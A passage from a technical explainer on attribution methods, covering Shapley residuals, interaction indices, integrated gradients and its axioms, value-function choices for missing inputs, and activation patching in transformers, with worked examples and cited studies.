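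The differences between the fitted heights are called a gradient. Subtracting the gradient from the flow leaves a remainder that only circulates, so as much enters each corner as leaves it. This split is the *Hodge decomposition* of the flow. The remainder does not affect the Shapley value.

For part 1 of a two-part AND system, the component game is 1/4 on {1}, −1/4 on {2} and 1/2 on {1, 2}.

| Edge | Flow of part 1 (AND) | Fitted difference | Remainder (AND) | Remainder (OR) |
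|---|---|---|---|---|
| None to {1} | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| None to {2} | 0 | −1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| {1} to {1, 2} | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| {2} to {1, 2} | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 |

The remainder has size 1/4 on all four edges, and OR gives the same sizes with opposite signs. With two parts, the size is always a quarter of the interaction. For the bank's two-input forecast, it is $50,000 on each edge.

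Part 1 gets 1/4 at the corner {1} even though it has produced nothing there. Lim (2021), in *Hodge Theoretic Reward Allocation for Generalized Cooperative Games on Graphs*, interprets the component game as a part's expected total contribution along a random walk that can remove parts as well as add them. In the AND system, when a walk goes from the empty set to {1}, its last step comes from the empty set three times in four, and part 1's total is then 0. One time in four the walk arrives through {2} and {1, 2}, and part 1 earns 1, so its expected total is 1/4.

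The best fit also depends on the weight given to each edge. Stern and Tettenhorst fitted the glove game twice, first with equal weights and then with larger weights on edges between larger groups. The left-glove owner's component game was 2/3 at the full set both times, but its value at the corner where that owner is alone changed from 5/12 to 16/31. So remainders are comparable only when the edge weights are the same, even though every weighting that treats the parts alike gives the same Shapley values.

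### Shapley residuals

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) calls the remainder the part's *Shapley residual* and proposes attaching it to the part's credit as a warning. The residual is zero exactly when the part contributes the same amount in every context. For each sensor in the alarm, it has magnitude 1/3 on the four edges where the sensor joins and 1/6 on the other eight, so it detects the interaction that the gap missed. A group's residual is the sum of its members' residuals, and it is zero when the group as a whole doesn't interact with anything outside it.

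Kumar and colleagues compare two models, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃, at the point where all three inputs are 1. The inputs are independent with mean zero, and an absent input is replaced by its average. Both models output 3, and every input has a Shapley value of 1 in both. But raising x₂ by one unit adds 1 to the first model's output and 2 to the second's. In the second model, the residuals of x₁ and of the pair {x₂, x₃} are zero, while those of x₂ and x₃ individually are not. An analyst can conclude from these residuals that x₂ and x₃ interact only with each other.

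Their other example is a university that admits applicants by the rule g + d − 2dg > 0, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 for one department and −1 for the other. The rule admits an applicant only when g and d have different signs, so the university rejects an applicant with g = 1 and d = 1, whose score is 0. If gender and department are independent and each averages zero, this applicant has v(none) = 0, v(gender) = 1, v(department) = 1 and v(both) = 0. This is the XOR system, so both Shapley values are 0, even though the university would have admitted a man who applied to the same department. The residual has magnitude 1/2 on every edge.

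A residual can be nonzero even when the model contains no interaction. Kumar and colleagues also consider the additive model x₁ + 3x₂ for two inputs with correlation α. If v(S) is the expected output given the inputs in S, each known input also carries information about the other. At the point (1, 1), the Shapley values are 1 + α and 3 − α, and both residuals have length 2α. These residuals measure overlap in the data, and they vanish if v is instead computed by drawing the absent inputs independently of the known ones.

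In a test on real data, Kumar and colleagues trained a small decision tree to predict from the light level and the hour whether an office was occupied, then explained 1,000 predictions. In one group with light readings around 320, the Shapley value of light was close to zero but its residual was large. The following figures are for a reading of 320 at hour 10.

| Inputs known | Expected probability that the office is occupied |
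|---|---|
| Neither | 0.24 |
| Hour | 0.25 |
| Light | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.01 |

Light adds 0.16 when it comes first and subtracts 0.24 when it comes last, for an average of −0.04. Someone who saw only the average might drop light from the explanation, although at that hour it moves the prediction from 0.25 to 0.01.

In a system this small, the gap would have given the same warning without a least-squares fit. The residual is more useful with three or more parts, where it covers every context at once. Its length alone cannot distinguish AND from OR, because their residuals differ only in sign. Calculating the residual exactly also requires v for every subset, which Kumar and colleagues say limits the calculation to 20 or 30 inputs. They had not tested whether the warning helps people make better decisions.

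### Interaction indices

A residual shows that a part interacts with others but doesn't show which ones. An *interaction index* assigns credit to groups of parts as well as to single parts. *What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, the introduction to shapiq, a software package for computing such indices, gives an example from a model of Californian house prices. For a $454,000 house near San Francisco, longitude and latitude both have positive Shapley values. When pairs can also receive credit, longitude still has a large share of its own, but latitude's share moves to the pair because latitude matters mainly in combination with longitude.

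The four-term interaction, which also appears in activation patching, can be measured in any context T:

I(T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T).

*Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games* (Chang, Lee and Choi, 2025) proves that a part's Shapley value is its first-in effect plus a weighted sum of its pair interactions in all contexts. In one of the paper's examples, the output is the sum of two maxima, one over four players worth 1, 1, 1 and 4 and the other over four players worth 6, 6, 6 and 7. The player worth 7 receives 2.5 and the player worth 4 receives 3.25, because the 7 has close substitutes and the 4 does not. Chang and colleagues consider the 7 undervalued and suggest counting only the positive interactions, which gives the two players credits of 7 and 4. All eight credits then sum to 32 for an output of 11, so they show what each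 player could achieve but no longer divide the output among the players.

The *Shapley interaction index* averages I(T) over all contexts, giving each context size equal weight. Like the Shapley value, it can hide opposite effects. Two of the alarm's sensors have an interaction of 1 when the third is off and −1 when it is on, so their index is 0. The index and the ordinary Shapley values together also do not satisfy completeness.

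Three other indices restore completeness. The user chooses a maximum group size, called the order, and each index has its own way of crediting smaller groups with the effects of larger ones.

- *Shapley-Taylor* gives every group below the maximum size its Möbius coefficient. Groups of the maximum size get their own coefficients plus equal shares of the coefficients of all the larger groups that contain them.
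- *Faith-Shap* chooses the credits that best predict v for every set when we add up the credits of the groups inside it. It uses weighted least squares and requires an exact match for the empty and full sets.
- *n-Shapley values*, which Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) introduced in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, use the Shapley interaction index for groups of the maximum size and adjust the credits of smaller groups to make the total correct.

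The table applies these indices, with a maximum size of two, to the alarm and to a safe that needs four keys.

| | Safe: each key | Safe: each pair | Alarm: each sensor | Alarm: each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/5 | 3/10 | 1/3 | 0 |
| n-Shapley values | −1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

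No two of the four keys achieve anything together, yet every index except the Möbius coefficient gives pairs credit, because it must assign the effect of all four keys to smaller groups. For the alarm, Shapley-Taylor gives all the credit to pairs, while Faith-Shap and the n-Shapley values give it all to single sensors. A claim that two inputs "interact strongly" therefore needs to include the name and order of the index.

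The disagreement disappears when the order is high enough. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if a function is a sum of terms with at most n inputs each, all three complete indices of order n agree and recover those terms. The result holds when v sets the known inputs by intervention, or when v conditions on them and the inputs are independent. Ordinary Shapley values are the case n = 1. At any order below the number of inputs, different functions can have the same credits. If two of these indices differ at order n, the function must contain interactions among more than n inputs. Agreement doesn't rule out such interactions, because Faith-Shap and the n-Shapley values of order two coincide for every function of three inputs, even when all three interact.

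Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, use the same connection for a test that needs no interaction index. They train an additive model, which sums a separate function of each input, on the same data as the original model. If it matches the original's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, they regard Shapley values as generally trustworthy in that case. The additive model fell far short at classifying birds in photographs. Matching predictions is the safer criterion, because Bordt and von Luxburg found that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training examples, tended to be less accurate than an additive model yet relied on very large interactions.

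Estimating interactions among many inputs requires precise values of v. The coefficient for a group of seven adds and subtracts 128 of these values, so independent errors in them produce an error about 11 times as large in the coefficient. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on functions that alternate like a checkerboard in several dimensions. With enough samples, they could measure a three-way interaction precisely. They could detect a seven-way interaction, but estimating it accurately would have taken too many samples to be practical, and small samples produced false interactions among fewer inputs.

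### From twenty parts to a thousand

When a system has only a few parts, you can measure every combination instead of estimating. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) covers five optional components of a language-model agent's instructions, which have only 32 combinations. In 183 cases, a component added more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. In such a system, repeatedly adding the most helpful component is an unreliable way to build a combination, since a component that looks useless early may become valuable later.

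Exact calculation is limited to around 20 parts, which have about a million subsets. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) computes Faith-Shap at that size by storing the calculation as a chain of small arrays. The method was up to 280 times faster than a baseline, but its running time still roughly doubles with each added part. Listing the groups also becomes a problem, because 1,000 words contain 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three.

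Larger systems are manageable only if most interactions are close to zero, a property called sparsity. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses sparsity to analyse language-model inputs with up to about 1,000 features, such as words or sentences. It describes v by its Fourier coefficients. Each coefficient corresponds to a group of features and compares the average of v over sets containing an even number of the group's members with the average over sets containing an odd number. The algorithm masks different combinations of features and runs the model on each masked input. It chooses the combinations using error-correcting codes, so it can identify the few large coefficients much as a receiver recovers a message from a noisy signal.

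In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX finds the double negative, whereas methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" separate positive credits. Kang and colleagues also studied an altered trolley problem where the trolley is heading away from the people. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered it wrongly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the usual version of the puzzle. This fits the evidence but would need a separate test.

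SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs to find interactions of up to five among 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. Interactions among larger groups of inputs usually come with interactions among smaller groups within them. In two tasks, more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one input from the most important groups were also important. Decision trees learn such nested patterns easily, so ProxySPEX trains a set of trees to predict the language model's output on masked inputs, then extracts the interactions from the trees.

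Butler and colleagues tested the method on film reviews and other passages of 256 to 512 words, using language models of up to 8 billion parameters. It predicted the models' output on randomly masked text roughly 15% to 25% more faithfully than an additive model did. They also applied it to a model's attention heads, which move information between words. The model stayed more accurate when they considered interactions between heads in choosing which to remove than when they scored each head separately.

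These results depend on which masks the researchers sample. A uniformly random mask keeps about half the words, so for a 400-word passage it almost never resembles the full text. An effect that needs ten particular words appears in only 1 of 1,024 such masks. Predictions on random masks can therefore be good even if they miss an interaction that matters for the actual input. XOR is difficult for a different reason, since its pair has a large Fourier coefficient while the single parts have none. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that their trees do worse on sparse functions without nesting.

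Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, also imitate v with trees, but their method, ProxySHAP, can correct for the trees' errors. It calculates the trees' interactions exactly, then estimates the interactions of the difference between the trees and the original model. Across 54 data sets, including language tasks, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, an earlier regression method, and it remained usable beyond 1,000 features. The correction is noisy for large groups. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 parts, or when the number of runs is far above n^(k−1) for interactions of up to k parts. With 1,000 parts and groups of three, that means far more than a million runs. Without the correction, the method gives the trees' interactions, which may differ from the model's.

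Even an accurate list of interactions may hold only for one wording of a prompt. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 50 open-source language models on multiple-choice questions. They made trivial changes to the prompt template, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS", and recomputed the interactions among the words of the question and options. Even when the model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the large interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Interactions among few words were more stable than those among many. To explain a model's general behaviour, an analyst should therefore recompute the interactions under several such rewordings and rely only on those that persist.

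## Attributing a model's output to its inputs

An input attribution explains one prediction by dividing the gap between that prediction and a baseline output among the model's inputs. In the bank's walk analysis, the previous forecast supplied an obvious value for every absent input. A model that scores loan applicants or labels photographs usually has no such reference point, but it can't run with an input missing, so the analyst has to choose a value. That choice defines v(S) and can determine whether the ordering matters.

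### What replaces a missing input

The simplest way to remove an input is to replace it with a fixed baseline value. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the resulting credits Baseline Shapley. To explain a loan refusal, they suggest a baseline that keeps the applicant's own values for inputs the applicant cannot change, such as age, so that only the other inputs receive credit.

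When no single baseline stands out, an analyst can average over the data instead. There are two common ways to do this:

- The *interventional* value function keeps the inputs in S at their actual values and draws the others from the whole data set: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
- The *conditional* value function, also called observational, draws the others only from cases that match the actual values in S: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

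The two functions are the same if the inputs are independent. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much they can differ when the inputs are dependent. Its example model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores x₂. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 0 or 1 equally often. When both are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so there is 1/2 to divide between the inputs.

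| Value function | Order | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | x₁, then x₂ | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | x₂, then x₁ | 0 | 1/2 |
| Conditional | Average | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Interventional | Either order | 1/2 | 0 |

Under the conditional function, this is an OR system at half scale, because knowing either input determines the other. The model contains no interaction, so the order dependence comes entirely from the correlation in the data.

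The same thing happens in any linear model with correlated inputs. Under the interventional function, an input with coefficient β, value x and mean μ gets a credit of β(x − μ) in every ordering. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the point (1, 1, 1), where each input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The interventional credits are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.8, then under the conditional function x₂ gets 2 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.4 when it comes before x₃ and only 0.4 when it comes after. Averaged over the orderings, x₂ gets 2.4 and x₃ gets 2.6.

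Conditional values are also hard to estimate. If the inputs are continuous, the data may contain no other case that shares even one value with the case being explained. Then v(S) equals the full prediction for every non-empty S, so the first input in each ordering gets all the credit, and averaging over the orderings gives every input the same credit. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of ten inputs, yet the conditional function gave credit to the other seven, and adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten credits identical. Treating similar values as matches reduced the problem, but there was no clear rule for how similar they should be.

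Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional function, arguing that a program's inputs cause its output regardless of the causal relationships in the outside world. The usual objection is that this function runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, such as a toddler's age with a height of six feet. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland favored the conditional function for this reason in applications to risk management. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both functions, including the conditional function's need for a further model of how the inputs depend on one another. Many users never choose between the two because, as Herren and Hahn (2022) note in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, the software determines which function is used.

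Chen and colleagues argue that the purpose should decide. An applicant who wants to know why a bank's model refused a loan needs credits that are "true to the model", while a biologist looking for genes that affect a disease needs credits that are "true to the data". They tested each case:

- For loans, they trained a logistic regression to predict default, then set each applicant's inputs to the average one at a time, starting with the highest credit. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional credits.
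- For genes, they took real measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional credit recovered more of the 40.

The loan result was almost inevitable, because in a model that is linear in the log-odds, setting an input to its mean changes the log-odds by exactly the interventional credit. The gene result is more informative, but the conditional function wasn't the only remedy. Chen and colleagues also tried an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, and found that this spread the credit without the conditional function.

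In another of their examples, a model of mortality did not use body mass index, but the conditional function gave that input credit because it correlates with inputs the model did use. Such credit could help an auditor detect whether a model has reconstructed a protected characteristic from other inputs, but it could also lead someone to believe that the model uses the characteristic directly, which is the danger Sundararajan and Najmi emphasise. Anyone reporting conditional credits should therefore state that they include indirect information.

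Correlation also causes a problem when developers retrain a model, because two equally accurate models may rank a pair of strongly correlated inputs in opposite orders. No single ranking can agree with both models, so a method must misrepresent one of them, change its ranking from model to model or leave the pair unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof of a more general result, checked in the formal language Lean. Fixing the value function does not avoid this problem.

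### Break-down explanations

Some tools show one ordering instead of averaging over all orderings. A *break-down* explanation is a walk analysis that starts from the average prediction and fixes the inputs at their actual values one at a time.

Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, applied the method to a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained on Titanic passenger records. For a two-year-old boy in second class, it predicted a 96.4% chance of survival, about 56 percentage points above the average prediction. The table gives the credits in percentage points.

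| Order | Sex | Age | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, class, age | −19.0 | +81.2 | −6.6 |
| Sex, age, class | −19.0 | +26.6 | +48.0 |
| Shapley values (SHAP) | −9 | +41 | +24 |

In the first ordering, the second-class ticket slightly lowers the boy's predicted chances, and in the second it is the main reason for his predicted survival. Most second-class passengers were adults, so the ticket makes little difference to the prediction for a male passenger of unknown age, but it greatly improves the prediction for a small boy because the model gives children in third class much worse odds. The Shapley value for class, +24, is not close to its contribution in either ordering.

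Gosiewska and Biecek propose two remedies. The first is to sample orderings and draw the range of each input's contributions on top of its bar in the chart. The second is a method called iBreakDown, which can treat a pair of inputs as a single step. It computes every input's first-in effect and every pair's interaction, then sorts them all by size. It adds the inputs and pairs in that order, skipping any that contain an input it has already added. For the boy, age and class together contribute 53.5 points.

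The joint step removes the dependence on whether age or class comes first, but sex's contribution still depends on its place in the order. Since the total is about 56 points, sex must have contributed about +2 in this explanation, compared with −19 when it came first.

The method can also report interactions where the model has none. Gosiewska and Biecek ran it on 28 data sets, including on models built from trees with a single split, which are additive by design. In three data sets, it found interactions in all 50 explanations of such a model. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute this to correlations in the data. The output scale may be another cause, because these models usually add up log-odds, and converting log-odds to probabilities makes the inputs interact.

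Showing interactions also makes an explanation harder to use. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) compared explanations of whole models. Explanations with explicit interactions tended to be more accurate, but machine learning practitioners were better at using additive ones in a range of tasks.

### Attribution along a path

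Inputs such as the brightness of a pixel can change gradually, so an analyst doesn't have to switch them one at a time. All the inputs can move together along a path γ(t), which starts at the baseline when t = 0 and reaches the actual input when t = 1. *Path attribution* gives input i the credit

A(i) = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) × γᵢ′(t) dt.

The partial derivative is the sensitivity of the output to input i at that point on the path, and γᵢ′(t) is the rate at which input i is changing. By the chain rule, the credits of all the inputs add up to the integral of the rate of change of f along the path, which is f(input) − f(baseline) for every path. This is the continuous form of telescoping, and as before it fixes the total credit but not how that credit is divided among the inputs.

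The partial derivative of f = xy is y with respect to x, and x with respect to y. Suppose the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1).

| Path | Credit to x | Credit to y |
|---|---|---|
| x first, then y | 0 | 1 |
| Along the curve y = x² | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| y first, then x | 1 | 0 |

If x moves first, y is still zero, so moving x has no effect. When y then moves, x is already 1, so the output rises from 0 to 1 and y gets all the credit. On the straight line both inputs equal t, and each gets ∫ t dt = 1/2. In this example, the credit to x is the area under the path in the unit square. For other functions of two inputs, the difference in credit between two paths is the integral of the mixed second derivative over the region between them. The mixed derivative plays the same role here as the interaction does for inputs that are either on or off.

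*Integrated gradients* is path attribution along the straight line. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. With baseline x′ and input x, the formula becomes

IG(i) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

The formula is equivalent to a rule for sharing costs that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. Integrated gradients corrects a fault in the simpler method of taking the gradient only at the input. For example, suppose a function rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the simpler method gives the input no credit, even though the input accounts for the whole change in output from the baseline. Integrated gradients gives the input a credit of 1. The computation usually takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations, even for an image with thousands of pixels.

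An input that equals its baseline gets zero credit because of the factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′). *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out that with a black baseline, the black pixels of a blackbird get no credit even if the network relies on them to recognise the bird.

### Whether axioms single out the straight line

Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line with two claims, neither of which is true as stated. The first is that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the null player axiom and implementation invariance, which requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same credits. The second is that the straight line is the only path that always gives interchangeable inputs equal credit.

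Lundstrom and colleagues found the error in the first step. The claim rests on a theorem from economics that assumes costs never fall as demand rises and shares are never negative. Neural networks do not meet those conditions, and without them a path may double back. For f = xy, a path could go once around the unit square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then straight to (1, 1). This gives x a credit of −1/2 and y a credit of 3/2. The credits sum to 1 and the method satisfies the other axioms, but x gets negative credit even though raising it never lowers the output.

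To repair the theorem, Lundstrom and colleagues added the axiom of non-decreasing positivity, under which no input may receive negative credit if the output never falls as the inputs move from baseline to actual values. Any method that satisfies this axiom, completeness, linearity and the null player axiom is an average over paths along which no input reverses direction. This result is the continuous counterpart of Weber's theorem on random-order values, with non-decreasing positivity in the role of monotonicity.

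*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) refutes the second step by giving other paths that also preserve symmetry. The symmetry condition applies only to inputs that have the same baseline and final value, so a method can use a path that isn't straight when these values differ. The paper describes its counterexample as artificial and still recommends the straight line as the simplest choice.

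Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, closed this gap with *affine scale invariance*, the requirement that credits not depend on units, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit. One can then rescale every input to run from 0 to 1. This gives all the inputs the same start and end, so symmetry forces them to move together.

That result covers only methods that use a single path. The Shapley value averages over n! paths, each of which changes the inputs one at a time, and it satisfies the same symmetry and scale axioms. Choosing between the two methods requires a further axiom, and each method has a reasonable one that favors it.

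Integrated gradients satisfies *proportionality*, which requires the credits to be proportional to the inputs when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example (x₁ + x₂)³ at x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1, where the output is 216. Integrated gradients gives credits of 180 and 36, in the ratio 5 to 1. The Shapley values are 170 and 46, which are not proportional to the inputs.

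*Demand monotonicity* is a reason to prefer the Shapley value to integrated gradients. It requires that if raising an input never lowers the output, raising it must not lower its credit. Integrated gradients violates this for the function min(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline. At x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 1, x₁ is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline, so it gets the full credit of 0.9. If x₁ rises to 1.1, x₂ is smaller and x₁ gets no credit. When the two inputs are equal, the partial derivatives do not exist on the line, so integrated gradients is undefined. The Shapley value splits the output equally between the inputs in all three cases.

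The axioms therefore rule out many methods but leave more than one. Preferring proportionality assumes that inputs should change together, and nothing in the model can confirm that assumption.

### Where the two averages agree

On the cube whose corners are the sets of present inputs, the Shapley value averages over walks along the edges, while integrated gradients follows the diagonal through the middle. In 1972 the game theorist Guillermo Owen found a way to compute the Shapley value along the diagonal too. Let each part i be present with probability qᵢ, independently of the others. Owen's *multilinear extension* is the expected value of v:

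F(q₁, …, qₙ) = Σ v(S) × Π qᵢ × Π (1 − qⱼ),

where the sum runs over all sets S, the first product over the parts i in S and the second over the parts j outside it.

Now let every part arrive at a random time between 0 and 1, which makes all orderings equally likely. If part i arrives at time t, each of the others is already there with probability t. The expected marginal contribution of part i is then the partial derivative of F at the point (t, …, t), and averaging over arrival times gives

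φ(i) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂qᵢ(t, …, t) dt.

This is the formula for integrated gradients, with F in place of f. The two methods therefore agree when f is multilinear, meaning that its graph is a straight line in each input when the others are held fixed. The product xy is multilinear, and so is the bank's forecast, which is the loan balance times the loss rate. Both methods credit the balance with $0.5 million and the loss rate with $1.1 million.

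Integrated gradients and the Shapley value give different credits for f = x²y. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where x = y = t, the partial derivatives are 2xy = 2t² and x² = t², so integrated gradients gives x a credit of 2/3 and y a credit of 1/3. The Shapley value uses only the corners of the unit square, where x²y equals xy. Since xy is an AND system, each input gets 1/2.

Sundararajan and Najmi show how averaging over orderings leads to integrated gradients. They divide each input's change into m small steps, treat each step as a separate part, and average the credit over all orderings of the steps. As m grows, most orderings stay close to the straight line from the baseline to the input, and the average approaches integrated gradients. For x²y, with both inputs going from 0 to 1, the credit to x is 1/2 when each input moves in one step, 7/12 when each moves in two, and approaches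 2/3 as m grows.

The better choice depends on which intermediate inputs make sense. If an input is either present or absent, as with a field on a form, only the corners correspond to real cases, and the difference between x and x² has no meaning because they are equal at 0 and 1. For a photograph, the diagonal passes through darker versions of the same picture, while the corners combine some of its pixels with black ones. Integrated gradients also needs a usable gradient, so it doesn't work for models such as random forests.

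### What credits cannot say about nearby inputs

All these credits explain the full change from baseline to input, but people often use them to predict the effect of a small change. A rejected applicant may want to know whether raising or lowering an input would help (*algorithmic recourse*). A hospital may want to know whether a model responds to a watermark on an X-ray. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at such tasks.

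The problem can arise even in a model with one input. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1. Model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 1. Model B's output rises from 0 to 1.5 at the halfway point, then falls steadily to 1 at the actual input. Completeness requires a credit of 1 in both cases, yet a slightly larger input would raise model A's output and lower model B's. One input has only one ordering, so the spread over orderings is zero for both models and would not reveal this difference.

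The general theorem states that, for any number of inputs, any behaviour of the model near the input and any credit, some model has both that behaviour and that credit. Linearity extends the argument from one input to many because it makes each input's credit in an additive model depend only on that input's own term. The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood and that the class of models includes simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks of reasonable size do. In the worst case, any test based on the credits has a true positive rate no higher than its false positive rate.

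A worst-case result does not show whether the failure is common. Bilodeau and colleagues studied random models of the form axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, the sign of the credit disagreed with the direction of the local effect between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image data sets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test of recourse and of sensitivity to small changes. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, such as the gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods performed close to guessing on images.

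Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values as evidence that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The XOR system shows why this inference is unsafe.

Their remedy is to define the task first and then query the model directly, for example by varying an input to see whether the output changes. The number of runs needed depends on how abruptly the output can change. In one example, ten pixels contain a watermark and the output can change no faster than the input. Detecting a 1% effect from a 5% change with over 90% reliability and no false alarms then takes about 20,000 runs.

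Chen and colleagues defended Shapley values against earlier criticism by arguing that each version is sound when the application calls for it. Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier (2026) likewise say in *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* that the scores are meaningful only if the parts and the value function suit the application. This agrees with the advice to start from the task, but the theorem still applies, because it holds for every complete and linear method whatever its value function. This condition does explain why credits worked in the loan experiment, where the applicants moved each input all the way to its average, which was the baseline, and the model was linear in the log-odds. For a nonlinear model, one would have to measure the last-in effect instead.

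### Attribution for language models

Attributing a language model's output to the words in its prompt also requires a way to represent a missing word, and there is no average word to substitute. An analyst can delete the word, mask it with a neutral symbol, or shrink its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, towards zero. Sundararajan and colleagues use the zero embedding as the baseline for text. Deletion may leave an ungrammatical sentence, and the straight line from an embedding to zero passes through points that correspond to no word.

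The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is strongest for masking, because researchers can compare an attribution's predictions with the model's actual output on masked text. In these comparisons, the interaction-based explanations of Butler and colleagues predict the output better than single-word credits do. That accuracy may not carry over to reworded text, given how unstable Qin and colleagues found the interactions to be. Running a reworded prompt is therefore a more reliable way to learn how the model responds to it than predicting the response from an attribution.

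## Patching one component at a time

Removing a component from a neural network, like removing an input, requires putting something in its place. *Activation patching* uses the component's activation (the numbers it computes for a given prompt) from a run of the same network on a different prompt. A researcher overwrites the original activation with this one, lets the later layers run as usual and measures the change in the output.

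Most of this research uses transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads and a feed-forward network called an MLP. Every component adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*, which later components take as input.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find where the model represents the landmark, a researcher runs "The Louvre is in", saves the activations, and then runs the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by the corresponding saved one. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. Patching from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt would instead find components that represent the language.

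Researchers usually call the prompt that produces the behaviour *clean* and the altered one *corrupted*, and they can patch in two directions:

- *Denoising* runs the corrupted prompt and restores one component's clean activation. It tests whether the component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back.
- *Noising* runs the clean prompt and gives one component its corrupted activation. It tests whether the component is necessary.

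Ablation resembles noising but needs no second prompt, since it replaces the activation with zeros or with an average over a data set.

### The component and its bypass

We can see how the two directions relate by treating the network as a system of two parts, the component and everything that reaches the later layers without passing through it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the second part the *bypass*. For an attention head, the bypass consists of the residual stream from earlier layers and the other heads in the same layer. With the corrupted prompt as the baseline, four runs give the complete value function.

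| Run | Component | Bypass | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompt | Corrupted | Corrupted | v(none) |
| Denoising | Clean | Corrupted | v(component) |
| Noising | Corrupted | Clean | v(bypass) |
| Clean prompt | Clean | Clean | v(both) |

The denoising effect is v(component) − v(none), the component's first-in effect. The noising effect is v(both) − v(bypass), its last-in effect. Choosing between denoising and noising therefore means choosing an ordering, and the two effects differ by the interaction between the component and its bypass.

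Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with three components, A, B and C, of which only C connects to the output. In one version of the circuit, C is active if both A and B are clean, and in the other, it is active if at least one of them is. The table shows whether patching a single component changes the output.

| Component patched | AND, denoising | AND, noising | OR, denoising | OR, noising |
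|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

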